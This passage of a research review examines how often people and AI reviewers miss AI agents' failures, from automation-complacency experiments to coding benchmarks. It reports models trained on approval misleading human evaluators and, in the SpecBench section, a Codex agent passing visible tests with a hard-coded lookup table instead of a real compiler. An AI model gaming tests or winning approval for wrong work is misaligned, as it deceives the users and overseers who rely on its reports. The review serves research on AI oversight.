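Chen and Howe had less success with a similar method, which they hoped could replace the Australian practice of having two radiologists read every breast scan. They halved the number of real images each volunteer checked and used the time saved to add images with known targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the experiment with more realistic images, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and were no better overall at distinguishing images with a target from those without. They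 had become more willing to report a target, the opposite of the shift that Caruso and colleagues describe. This may still be worthwhile if missing a failure is much worse than raising a false alarm.

### Machines that are wrong too often

People are quicker to suspect an unreliable machine, but using one can still leave them worse off. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that puts the critical level of reliability at about 70% to 75%, below which people who use an automated aid may make more mistakes than people without one. They often keep using the aid anyway, because it saves effort they can spend on other tasks.

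In Zhang and colleagues' own experiment, students decided whether a shape was more like a circle or an ellipse, with advice from an aid that was right either 82% or 50% of the time. Since there were only two answers, the worse aid was no better than a coin toss. The students could have ignored it, but they took longer to answer correctly with it than on their own.

Zhang and colleagues excluded 4 of the 36 students from the analysis. On difficult shapes, these four had answered wrongly more than half the time when the better aid gave wrong advice, which the researchers took as a sign that they weren't engaging with the task. Excluding them was reasonable for a study of how efficiently people decide, but they may be the most relevant participants for studying unnoticed failures, because complacent users don't engage either.

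Gawron describes two experiments by Victor Riley on whether people stop using automation after it fails. In the first, students had to correct the position of a drifting marker and sort characters into letters and numbers. They could hand the sorting to an automatic system that was right either 50% or 90% of the time. Only 35% used it under normal conditions and 50% when they were busy, but the share using it didn't fall after it failed. In the second experiment, a third of the pilots kept using the automation throughout the period when it was failing.

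These results weaken the argument that people soon withdraw a visibly bad agent, because some people evidently don't. However, the experiments were short and little depended on the outcome. A company that loses money through a bad agent has more reason to stop using it than a student sorting characters does.

Treating 70% as a pass mark for AI agents would be a mistake, because the figure comes from research on aids for decisions people could also make alone. In that setting, "worse than none" has a clear meaning. But many people ask agents for work they couldn't do themselves, such as writing a program. Without the agent, they may have no program, and whether that is better than having a faulty one depends on what they would have done with it.

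### Errors on easy tasks

According to research that Zhang and colleagues cite, a machine's failures on easy tasks damage trust and reliance more than its failures on difficult ones, because people notice them more. A user who could easily have done the task can see at once that the answer is wrong, and may wonder how well the machine handles harder questions.

This is good evidence that users can tell when an agent is weak. A user will notice when an agent fails at simple requests, and may then check its other work more carefully. But the user's suspicion depends on which tasks the agent fails, not on how many. Suppose two agents each fail 10 tasks in 100, one on sums the user can do mentally and the other on legal questions the user can't judge. The user will probably distrust the first and rely on the second, although they are equally reliable.

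People also start with expectations about machines. Merritt and colleagues cite research in which people who believed that a machine either works perfectly or doesn't work at all lost more trust after an error. Zhang and colleagues describe a study in which researchers told people that an aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, when it was always 75% reliable. People who were told 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability, while those who were told 90% judged it more accurately. A developer's claims about an agent could therefore affect how users judge it, whatever its actual failure rate.

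Losing trust in a machine doesn't necessarily make someone better at catching its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which participants adjusted their trust as an aid's reliability changed, but the adjustments didn't predict how well people identified its failures. Bailey did find that monitoring got worse as trust rose, but reliability was also rising and may have caused both changes.

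### Experiments in which reliability made little difference

Some researchers have looked for complacency and found little or none. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people used a program that recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. The program was right on either 65% or 90% of missions, and people could accept its choice or take the other vehicle. Overall, its reliability had no significant effect on how often people rejected a wrong recommendation.

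People who saw a fuller account of the program's calculations did reject a larger share of wrong recommendations from the less reliable program (76%) than from the more reliable one (65%). People who saw the shorter account rejected 67% of the more reliable program's wrong recommendations, so the extra detail didn't help people catch its errors. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people didn't examine the detail closely when the program was usually right. Each person using the more reliable program saw at most 12 wrong recommendations, so these percentages are imprecise.

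Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, tested whether people's minds wander more when they supervise a reliable machine. Sixteen volunteers from a French aerospace laboratory watched an autopilot steer a drone past 67 groups of obstacles. The autopilot chose the wrong side 27 times in one session and 5 times in the other. The volunteers trusted the worse autopilot less, but reported thoughts unrelated to the task about equally often in both sessions.

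The volunteers also caught most of the errors, on average 87% of the worse autopilot's 27 and 92% of the better one's 5. (Gouraud and colleagues' text attaches these results to the wrong sessions, but the number of errors shows which session each belongs to.) Detection was therefore no worse with the better autopilot. The average volunteer missed 3.6 errors by the worse autopilot and 0.4 by the better one. This ninefold difference is mostly because the worse autopilot made 5.4 times as many errors, and partly because the volunteers missed a larger share of them (13% against 8%). The researchers hadn't designed the experiment to compare detection, and an average based on five errors per person is rough.

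These results conflict less with the complacency experiments than they seem to. Neither study gave people a competing manual task. Gegoff and colleagues' participants had up to a minute to judge each recommendation and nothing else to do. Gouraud and colleagues' volunteers had to click to acknowledge every turn the autopilot made, and an orange circle appeared when the drone got too close to an obstacle. It makes sense that people in these conditions stayed fairly alert, like the people in the 1993 experiments who had only the gauges to watch. This explanation would be more convincing if someone had repeated either study with a second task.

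### From gauges to AI agents

The failures in these experiments were mostly simple signals, such as a pointer away from the centre of its scale or a letter T. Noticing one required the person to look in the right place and then to recognise what was there. If *a* is the share of failures that the person looks at and *r* is the share of those that the person recognises, then

*d* = *a* × *r*.

Becker and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment gives rough estimates of *a* and *r*. Without planted targets, people missed 32% of the letters they were searching for. They never looked at about 18% and looked at another 14% without reporting them, so *a* was about 0.82 and *r* about 0.83. Both would probably be higher for a single gauge with nothing else on the screen.

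An agent's silent failures probably have a much lower *r*. Most people in Dissanayake and colleagues' study checked the agent's work, yet they left most of the planted defects unrepaired. Experiments with gauges and letters are therefore useful for understanding how attention falls as reliability rises, but they provide little evidence about whether people would recognise an agent's mistakes when they pay attention.

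The researchers varied how often the machine failed but kept the look of each failure the same. A shifted pointer looked identical whether the computer missed 2 or 7 of the 16 malfunctions. This was the right way to isolate the effect of reliability, but improving an AI agent may change both how often it fails and how its failures look. If a better agent's mistakes are rarer and harder to recognise, *a* and *r* both fall, and *d* falls further than these experiments suggest. If training mainly removes mistakes that were hard to recognise, *r* could rise and partly make up for the lost attention.

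People also have more chances to notice an agent's failure. Parasuraman and colleagues gave participants ten seconds to notice a fault, whereas someone can reread an agent's report the next day or pass it to a colleague. On the other hand, Gouraud and colleagues note that professional operators spend thousands of hours with their systems, while these experiments lasted a few hours at most. Bailey and Scerbo's participants got worse over three sessions, and nobody knows where that decline would have stopped.

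## Experiments in which people and AI reviewers check AI work

Studies of language models can show how the failures themselves change as the machine improves, which the experiments with gauges and letters held fixed.

### From non-answers to wrong answers

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. Ten were from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project. Some were raw models, trained only to continue a piece of text. Developers had trained the others further to follow instructions, in many cases with human feedback.

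The models added numbers, solved anagrams, answered questions about geography and science, and did practical tasks such as rearranging an agenda. Zhou and colleagues worded every question in 15 ways and used simple rules to sort about 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant.

"Avoidant" is broader than abstention. It includes refusals and excuses, but also output that isn't an answer, which raw models tended to produce. For example, a raw model asked for a sum might continue with unrelated text. This requires no judgement by the model, but anyone who wanted the sum can see that it is missing.

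The models trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers than the raw models, but also more wrong ones. They avoided answering less often, and GPT-4 almost always gave an answer. Avoidance fell by more than correct answers rose, and plausible wrong answers made up the difference. Larger raw models also gave more wrong answers than smaller ones.

To see how this affects unnoticed failures, suppose a checker notices every non-answer and half of the wrong answers, whichever model they come from.

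| | Right | Non-answers | Wrong | *d* | Unnoticed failures per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early model | 20 | 50 | 30 | 0.81 | 15 |
| Later model | 50 | 6 | 44 | 0.56 | 22 |

The later model is much better, and its wrong answers are no more convincing than the early model's. It still produces more unnoticed failures, because it attempts questions on which the early model produced nothing usable. So on a fixed set of questions, *u* can rise with capability even if checkers spot wrong answers just as well.

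Zhou and colleagues also asked people, mostly non-experts recruited online, to mark models' outputs as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say that they were unsure. They plot how often people made the most dangerous mistake, accepting a wrong answer as correct, against the difficulty of the question. People rarely made this mistake on easy additions or on anagrams across a wider range of difficulty, which are simple to verify. They made it often on other questions, including ones they could tell were hard. Zhou and colleagues don't break these mistakes down by model, so we can't tell whether people accepted wrong answers from GPT-4 more often than those from weaker models.

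People might stop checking a stronger model too soon. Early models failed at sums like 20 + 183, so nobody used them for arithmetic. Later models could add 50-digit numbers, which gave people some reason to trust them, but they might still get 3913 + 92 wrong. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and no LLaMA model answered 60% of the easiest questions correctly.

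### Declining to answer in 2026

The models in that comparison are now old, and none of them used tools or reasoned at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues divided each model's wrong answers by all its responses that weren't correct, to measure how readily it answers when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis publishes a guess rate that is almost the same ratio, so it offers a rough check on whether the trend has continued.

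It hasn't continued everywhere. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis measured a guess rate of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, not far above the 4% for Gemini 4 Argon mentioned earlier. On the previous version of the test, it had measured 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. Leading models therefore differ widely in how often they replace a visible failure with a silent one.

The test behind these figures began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its main score penalises wrong answers but not refusals because, as Artificial Analysis (2025) explained, a test that rewards correct answers without penalising wrong ones encourages developers to build models that attempt every question. When the test appeared in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly.

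The description of that score implies that it is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If so, Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model, answers about 22 questions in 100 wrongly, since it gets 68% right and scores 46. Gemini 4 Carbon, which scores 54 with a guess rate of 11%, gets about 59 right and 5 wrong. Someone who believed every answer would therefore be misled more than four times as often by Claude Fable 5.1 as by Gemini 4 Carbon.

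Abstaining may be easiest on factual questions, since Mehta's coding agents usually edited code that was already correct instead of leaving it alone. But the figures show that a strong model need not produce many silent failures, and that the developer's choices about guessing can matter more than a difference of several points in accuracy.

### People checking an agent's code

*Looks Fine to Me* directly compares silent and visible failures. Dissanayake and colleagues gave each of 36 participants six short Python tasks. On two tasks the coding agent produced correct code, on two its code had a silent defect that the supplied checks missed, and on two its code had a defect that the checks caught.

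One task was to merge overlapping class times in the same room. In the silent version, the code also merged back-to-back classes, because it used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". In the visible version, the code returned nothing. A weak model could easily make either mistake.

Participants readily identified the visible failures, but the experiment made them very hard to miss. A comment beside the failed checks explained the problem, and nobody could move on until the checks passed. Dissanayake and colleagues give no detection rate for these tasks, and a rate near 100% would mostly show that the failed checks and the comment had alerted participants.

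As described earlier, people usually did some checking of their own but recognised fewer than half of the silent defects, even though the researchers had warned them that the supplied checks covered only basic functionality. Whether they recognised a defect depended mostly on the kind of checking they did. In 23 of the 71 tasks, their extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40, they tested a risk specific to the task, and all but five of those tests exposed the defect.

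In a billing task, for instance, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Of the silent defects, people repaired this one most often and the one that merged back-to-back classes least often.

Participants' confidence was a poor predictor of their success. They failed to repair a silent defect in 43 tasks, and in 34 of these (79%) they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. After the first three tasks they saw which of their solutions had been wrong, but their confidence hardly changed.

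Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went on repairs, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped in the other tasks. Frequent use of AI agents didn't help people find defects, but programming skill did.

Participants repaired 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, by which time they knew that the agent could be wrong and that passing the checks wasn't enough. They weren't more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but their checks were more often relevant, and they understood the results better.

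A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. They repaired 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This fits the finding from the 1993 cockpit experiments that people watch an erratic machine more closely, and it would mean that a weak agent's obvious failures help its user catch the silent ones. But the evidence is thin, because only six people encountered those 11 defects, and people repaired silent defects about as often at any point after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%).

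The researchers also interviewed 12 regular users of AI about their ordinary work. One said they examined an AI system's work at first, then handed tasks over once it seemed to be doing well, which is typical automation complacency. Another started paying close attention again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. The coding experiment couldn't test how such changes in attention depend on the quality of the agent, because everyone used the same one and the researchers had chosen its defects.

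### What people do when they know about the errors

A weak agent does less harm if people see its failures and stop using it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how strongly people respond to errors they already know about. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool failed on one, three or five of the diagrams, which were either the simplest or the most complex of the ten.

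Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The researchers picked a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under these rules, people do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth.

| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of a try at the demonstrated success rate |
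|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The last column is calculated for someone who expects to do as well as the demonstration and cares only about average winnings. People had reason to bid less than that, since they had to write the description themselves and might do it badly. With five times as many errors, the average bid fell by only 22%, while the value of a try fell by 44%. If people's use of a real agent fell in proportion to these bids, the worse agent would still produce nearly four times as many failures in total.

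The experiment also casts some doubt on the idea that mistakes on easy tasks put people off AI more than mistakes on hard ones. People bid an average of 23 cents after seeing errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after seeing errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthis and colleagues had predicted a clear gap, as the earlier research cited by Zhang and colleagues would suggest. They did find one after five errors among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI. Errors on easy diagrams also lowered people's general expectations of AI, but didn't noticeably lower their bids.

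These results don't measure *d*, because participants saw a summary of the tool's errors before they bid. Users of a real agent can react only to failures they notice, so their response would presumably be even weaker.

### Wrong answers from models trained on approval

The robot hand described earlier learned to look as if it was grasping an object because people rewarded what they saw. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in language models. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method also used to train the hand.

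The models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024. One answered questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the first model, one rewarded based on people's judgements of such arguments and the other based on general preferences between chatbot answers. Before training the programming model, they watched how people checked code. People wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

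People then judged the models' work without knowing whether it came from before or after this training. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes for each answer and could consult the story. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers counted accepted wrong answers only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

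| Task and reward | Wrong answers caught before training | Wrong answers caught after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward specific to the task | 59% | 35% |
| Stories, general reward | 53% | 30% |
| Programming | 70% | 52% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, so their failure rate *f* stayed about the same. But reviewers noticed a smaller share of the failures, *d*, so unnoticed failures rose by roughly 50% to 60%. After training, the story model selected or invented evidence for its wrong answers, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

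The weak models in the first column had only learned to imitate human answers and had not yet been rewarded for winning approval, but people still accepted between 30% and 47% of their wrong answers. These rates understate how often people failed to spot an error, because an evaluator who was exactly undecided counted as rejecting the answer. The story questions had two possible answers and a tight time limit, so people did not do much better than chance. The programming result is more persuasive, because people could run the code and still missed three wrong programs in ten.

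A later reanalysis weakens the claim about training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and found that it cut the stories short. In their full account on ICLR Blogposts, they estimate that in 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text wasn't enough to answer the question. The program that assigned rewards also never received the story, so a model trained this way could only learn to sound right.

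Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the story task with the general reward, this time supplying the whole story, using a newer model and having it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In their rerun of the original set-up, accuracy had slipped even though the reward went up. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance and didn't fall. Missing information therefore made a large difference to what the model learned, but it didn't fully explain the original result.

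They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators. The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short. According to ICLR Blogposts, the original researchers regard limited information as a realistic part of the design, but their paper doesn't mention it.

The measurements of human judgement still describe what happened with those models, but it is now doubtful whether ordinary training would produce the same effect. The dispute also suggests that training on approval is most likely to produce convincing mistakes when the agent is weak relative to the task, because an agent that can't earn approval by doing the task can earn it only by persuading the checker. This is the opposite of what people usually fear. Nobody has tested this prediction with human checkers and models of different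 strengths.

### AI reviewers that share the agent's mistakes

Many developers now have one model check another's work, because human review is slow and expensive. This works badly if both models make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), a measure of how similar two models are, and examines how that similarity changes with capability.

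Simply counting how often two models agree would be misleading, since two very accurate models will agree on most questions by being right. CAPA therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>).

For a multiple-choice question, *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the probability that the two models pick the same option, averaged over all the questions. If model 1 gives option *o* the probability *p*<sub>1</sub>(*o*) and model 2 gives it *p*<sub>2</sub>(*o*), the figure for one question is the sum of *p*<sub>1</sub>(*o*) × *p*<sub>2</sub>(*o*) over the options. The chance level assumes that the models are independent and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. If *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> are the average probabilities they give to the right option, and every question has *n* options, then

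*c*<sub>exp</sub> = *a*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *a*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *a*<sub>2</sub>) / (*n* − 1).

A κ of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and a κ of 1 means they always agree. When two models are both wrong, they count as agreeing only if they choose the same wrong option.

In a hypothetical example, two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. Both are right on 70, both choose the same wrong option on 10, and only one is right on the other 20, so they agree on 80% of the questions. Independent models with the same accuracy would agree on about 65%, so κ is about 0.42.

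If one of these models reviews the other by working out its own answer and rejecting any answer that differs, it accepts the 10 mistakes they share and catches the rest. The table compares this pair with independent pairs.

| Agent and reviewer | *f* | *d* | Unnoticed failures per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 40% accurate, independent mistakes | 0.60 | 0.80 | 12 |
| Both 80% accurate, independent mistakes | 0.20 | 0.93 | 1 |
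| Both 80% accurate, 10 shared mistakes | 0.20 | 0.50 | 10 |

The better pair makes a third as many mistakes as the weak one, but anyone relying on the reviewer loses nearly all of that benefit because the agent and reviewer make the same mistakes. The weak pair's reviewer is of limited use, because it would also reject 60% of the agent's correct answers.

Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. Nine judges marked free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong, using only their own knowledge. They gave higher marks to models whose choices on multiple-choice versions of the questions resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy.

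In one example, a large Qwen model acting as judge accepted 71% of answers from a small Qwen model and 67% from a large Llama model. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right only 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. If the models did no better without the options, the judge must have accepted at least half of the small model's wrong answers and at least a third of the Llama model's. The weaker model's failures may therefore have been harder for this judge to notice, perhaps because the two Qwen models had similar blind spots. However, the researchers chose this single example to illustrate favouritism, and the estimated shares of wrong answers accepted are minimums.

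To study capability more broadly, they sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models had higher κ on two large sets of questions. Question difficulty explained little of the increase, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. An agent and a reviewer from the top group are therefore more likely to share mistakes than two models from the bottom group, even if different companies built them.

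Even so, *d* need not fall as models improve. Better judges gave more weight to whether an answer was right, while similarity influenced the smaller judges more. A strong reviewer can also answer more questions correctly. The evidence covers multiple-choice questions and models available by early 2025, and the researchers didn't test whether making a model less similar to its reviewer helps the reviewer catch more mistakes. Still, the results give developers a reason to consider how a reviewer's mistakes differ from the agent's, as well as how accurate it is.

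### Mistakes that people would make too

People can also share a model's mistakes. In 2025, 38 language models answered 383 logic problems based on a theory of human reasoning that predicts which false conclusions people will draw. In an invented problem of the same general type, we are told that either Ana is in the office and has the keys, or Ben is at home and has the car. We are also told that Ana is in the office. The tempting conclusion that she has the keys doesn't follow, because she could be in the office without them while Ben is at home with the car.

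A larger share of the stronger models' wrong answers matched the predicted human mistakes, though the correlation was modest (0.36). The stronger models didn't get more of the problems right, so *f* stayed roughly level. Reversing the order of the premises made many of the models less likely to commit these fallacies, as it does with people.

If a reviewer finds the model's false conclusion natural, they may read its argument carefully and still accept it. In the earlier formula, *d* = *a* × *r*, this lowers *r*, because the reviewer looks in the right place but doesn't recognise the mistake. On problems like these, *u* could rise as models become more capable.

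Bowkis and colleagues worry about the reverse, that AI agents will make mistakes no person would think to look for. Both concerns are reasonable, because people may overlook a strange mistake that they never check for, which lowers *a*, and accept a familiar one that they would have made themselves. But teachers and editors already know many familiar mistakes and can train people to look for them. Nobody asked people to check the models' answers to these logic problems, so the effect on *d* is a guess.

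### Which experiments compare weak and strong models

Very few of these experiments vary capability and measure detection at the same time.

| Source | Compares weaker and stronger models? | Measures detection? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Yes | Yes, by people, but reported by difficulty and not by model |
| Artificial Analysis | Yes | No |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | No, one agent with planted defects | Yes, by people |
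| Anthis and colleagues | No, one tool with a varied error rate | No |
| Wen and colleagues | No, accuracy barely changed | Yes, by people |
| Goel and colleagues | Yes | Indirectly, through the marks that AI judges gave |

The results contradict the prediction that *d* is close to 1 for weak models. It may be close to 1 for crashes and non-answers, but people missed a large share of small models' wrong answers, even before any training on approval.

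There is less direct evidence about strong models. Some give wrong answers where weaker models would give none, and their mistakes more often resemble those of other models and of people, both of which would lower *d*. But a few of the strongest models now decline most of the questions they can't answer, and better AI judges are more sensitive to whether an answer is right. The net effect probably varies a lot between models of the same strength.

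In the missing experiment, researchers would give people wrong answers to the same questions from a weak model and a strong one, without saying which was which, and count how many they accepted from each model. Zhou and colleagues have published their participants' responses along with the models' answers, so researchers may be able to make a first comparison without recruiting new participants.

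## Controlled tests comparing weaker and stronger models

Researchers can compare weak and strong agents on the same tasks by marking each piece of work twice, first with a quick check that a busy user might rely on and then with a stricter one. Work that passes the quick check but fails the stricter one counts as an unnoticed failure. No person examines the work, so the detection rate *d* in these tests is the share of failures that the quick check catches, and a human reviewer might catch more or fewer.

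### Wrong on every run

The easiest check is whether the agent submitted anything. Mehta applied it to the four models and 50 bugs described earlier, arguing that companies rarely have a trustworthy test for each new fix and so watch whether the job finished. GPT-5 submitted a patch on all 250 runs but fixed the bug on only 44% of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted on 70% of runs and fixed the bug on 50%, so choosing between the two by submission rate would favor the model that fixed fewer bugs.

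Mehta's main measure counts silent semantic failures, which are bugs for which a model submits a patch on all five runs and every patch is wrong. "Semantic" means that the patch is well-formed but does the wrong thing. This measure is narrower than the count in the earlier table, which treated every wrong patch as unnoticed. It leaves out a wrong patch if the same model fixed the bug, or submitted nothing, on another run, because someone comparing the runs might have seen a difference. The remaining failures would not be flagged by a monitor that counts submissions or by one that checks whether repeated runs turn out alike.

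Multiplying the failure rate *f* by the silent share of failures gives the number of silent failures per run.

| Model | *f* | Silent share of failed runs | Silent failures per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.82 | 0.80 | 66 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.35 | 0.40 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.50 | 0.16 | 8 |

Apart from Gemini, the worse the model, the larger the silent share of its failures. This is partly because of how silent failures are defined. A failed run counts as silent only if the other four runs on that bug also failed, and a model that usually fails will often fail five times in a row. If every bug were equally hard and the runs were independent, the other four would all fail with probability *f*<sup>4</sup>, where *f* is the model's failure rate. That is 45% for Llama 4, 10% for GPT-5 and under 2% for Claude. The real shares are much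 higher, so each model tends to fail repeatedly on the same bugs, but the definition still exaggerates the difference between the models. In the earlier table, which counts each run separately, at least nine in ten failures by each of these three models produced a patch.

Gemini is an exception to the pattern because it often submitted nothing, usually after running out of steps. For five of the bugs, it submitted nothing on all five runs. Mehta tried a detector that raises an alarm when an agent repeats the same three commands at least three times. It flagged Gemini's failures on all five of those bugs and raised no false alarms on Claude or GPT-5, so a monitor could have detected these failures without any information about the code.

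A model that submits fewer patches is also not necessarily better at judging when to abstain. GPT-5 always submitted a patch when the bug was real, but in the earlier test, where Mehta had already fixed the bugs, it abstained far more often than Gemini.

The models' silent failures were largely on the same bugs. The overlap that Mehta reports suggests that Llama 4, the weaker model, failed silently on about 17 of the 19 bugs where GPT-5 did, and on about 16 others. Seven bugs produced silent failures in at least three of the four models, so comparing one model's fix with another's might not have exposed those failures. Another 16 bugs produced a silent failure in only one model, and a second model could have helped expose those.

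Simple instructions had little effect. Mehta told GPT-5 and Claude to state their understanding of the bug before editing anything, and in a separate trial told GPT-5 to write a failing test first. Neither instruction changed the share of successful runs by more than two percentage points. When GPT-5 wrote a test first, the number of bugs on which it failed silently fell from 19 to 16, but it fixed no more bugs overall.

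All 50 bugs come from Python projects. Python runs code without first checking it for many kinds of mistakes, and Mehta suggests that a stricter language might make some silent failures visible.

### Passing the tests an agent can see

Running tests is a much better check than counting patches, but it loses its value once the agent has worked to pass those same tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, the agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests that it could run any number of times. The researchers kept a second set hidden.

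The visible tests try one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine features. In the database task, for example, one visible test joins two tables and another groups the results, while a held-out test does both in a single query. The specification requires these combinations, and a reference program passes both sets. If *s*<sub>visible</sub> and *s*<sub>held-out</sub> are the shares of tests that a program passes, the gap is

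Δ = *s*<sub>visible</sub> − *s*<sub>held-out</sub>.

All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the weaker models did substantially worse on the held-out tests, so the gaps between their visible and held-out results were larger. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects that is a rough guide to programming ability.

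Once a program passes every visible test, those tests can't detect any remaining faults, so for that checker *d* is zero and *u* equals *f*, whichever agent wrote the program. The weaker agent then leaves more unnoticed faults because its programs contain more faults. Someone who saw only the test results couldn't tell the two agents apart, which is worse than the common assumption allows for.

Larger tasks produced larger gaps between visible and held-out test pass rates. The 90th percentile of the gap, the level that one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), and the 27-point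 figure describes the worst runs, not typical ones. But a strong agent on a long task could easily leave a larger gap than a weak agent on a short one, and people give longer tasks to agents they consider strong.

Strong agents also had large gaps on these tasks. Claude Code, a coding program running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points under all three methods of organising repeated attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the leading models of early 2026, so the tendency for stronger models to have smaller gaps is loose.

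Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap" and treat any positive value as a sign that the agent gamed the visible tests. A correct program would have no gap, but an agent too weak to write a correct program will have one even if it tried to do the whole task. Similarly, a student who can add fractions and multiply them, but gets lost when a problem requires both, hasn't cheated on the easier exercises.

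Several of the study's results support this objection. The most common fault was code that handled each feature separately and couldn't pass information between them. One such database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, and Zhao and colleagues say the agent wasn't deliberately gaming the tests. They also tried adding tests of combined features to the visible set. In the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so it seems the agent could do the work but had lacked a reason to. In the task of writing a compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run, the gap grew by 25 points. On several other tasks it hardly changed, probably because the agents couldn't do what the new tests required.

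The clearest case is a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote earlier under human supervision. Its developers never used SpecBench's tests, so it could not have been built to game them, yet it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all of the difference came from programs with errors, which the compiler accepted when it should have rejected them. The large public test collection that guided its development contains only valid programs. A gap of 14.5 points can therefore arise without gaming, because the tests used in development left out a kind of program.

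The visible tests miss faults from both gaming and inability, so the distinction makes no difference to someone who relies on those tests. It matters a good deal for attribution, though, and somebody has to read the code because a gap alone can't show why the agent fell short.

On the compiler task, OpenAI's Codex agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the answers in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked them up. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier attempt in the same run was a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE, the search method that organised the attempts, selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. It thus replaced a compiler whose flaws were clear from its test results with a useless program that looked nearly perfect.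 Anyone who opened the file or tried a new program would have noticed the problem immediately.

Zhao and colleagues found such deliberate exploits rare. But giving agents more attempts didn't reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it, as the earlier argument about retrying against a fixed checker suggests. In their previous experiment on speeding up code for graphics chips, reported in an appendix, the gap between how often agents improved a simple speed measure and how often they improved real performance grew from 26 percentage points after 10 steps to 58 after 100.

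All four researchers work at Weco AI, and three of them co-wrote the paper that introduced AIDE. They therefore had an interest in how AIDE performed, but the results were not very favorable to it. Codex got its best held-out scores with AIDE, but AIDE produced the largest gap with OpenCode, another coding program, and it selected the lookup table.

### Insecure code from a small model

Tests of what a program does may also miss a security flaw, because the program can behave correctly until someone attacks it. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* examines 1,030 runs in which seven agent programs, all running GPT-4o-mini (a small OpenAI model from 2024), tried to write or repair security-sensitive Python code. Among the code that parsed and passed the available functional tests, an automatic scanner and a scoring rule flagged 252 pieces as suspicious. The researchers read these and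 confirmed that 170 were insecure.

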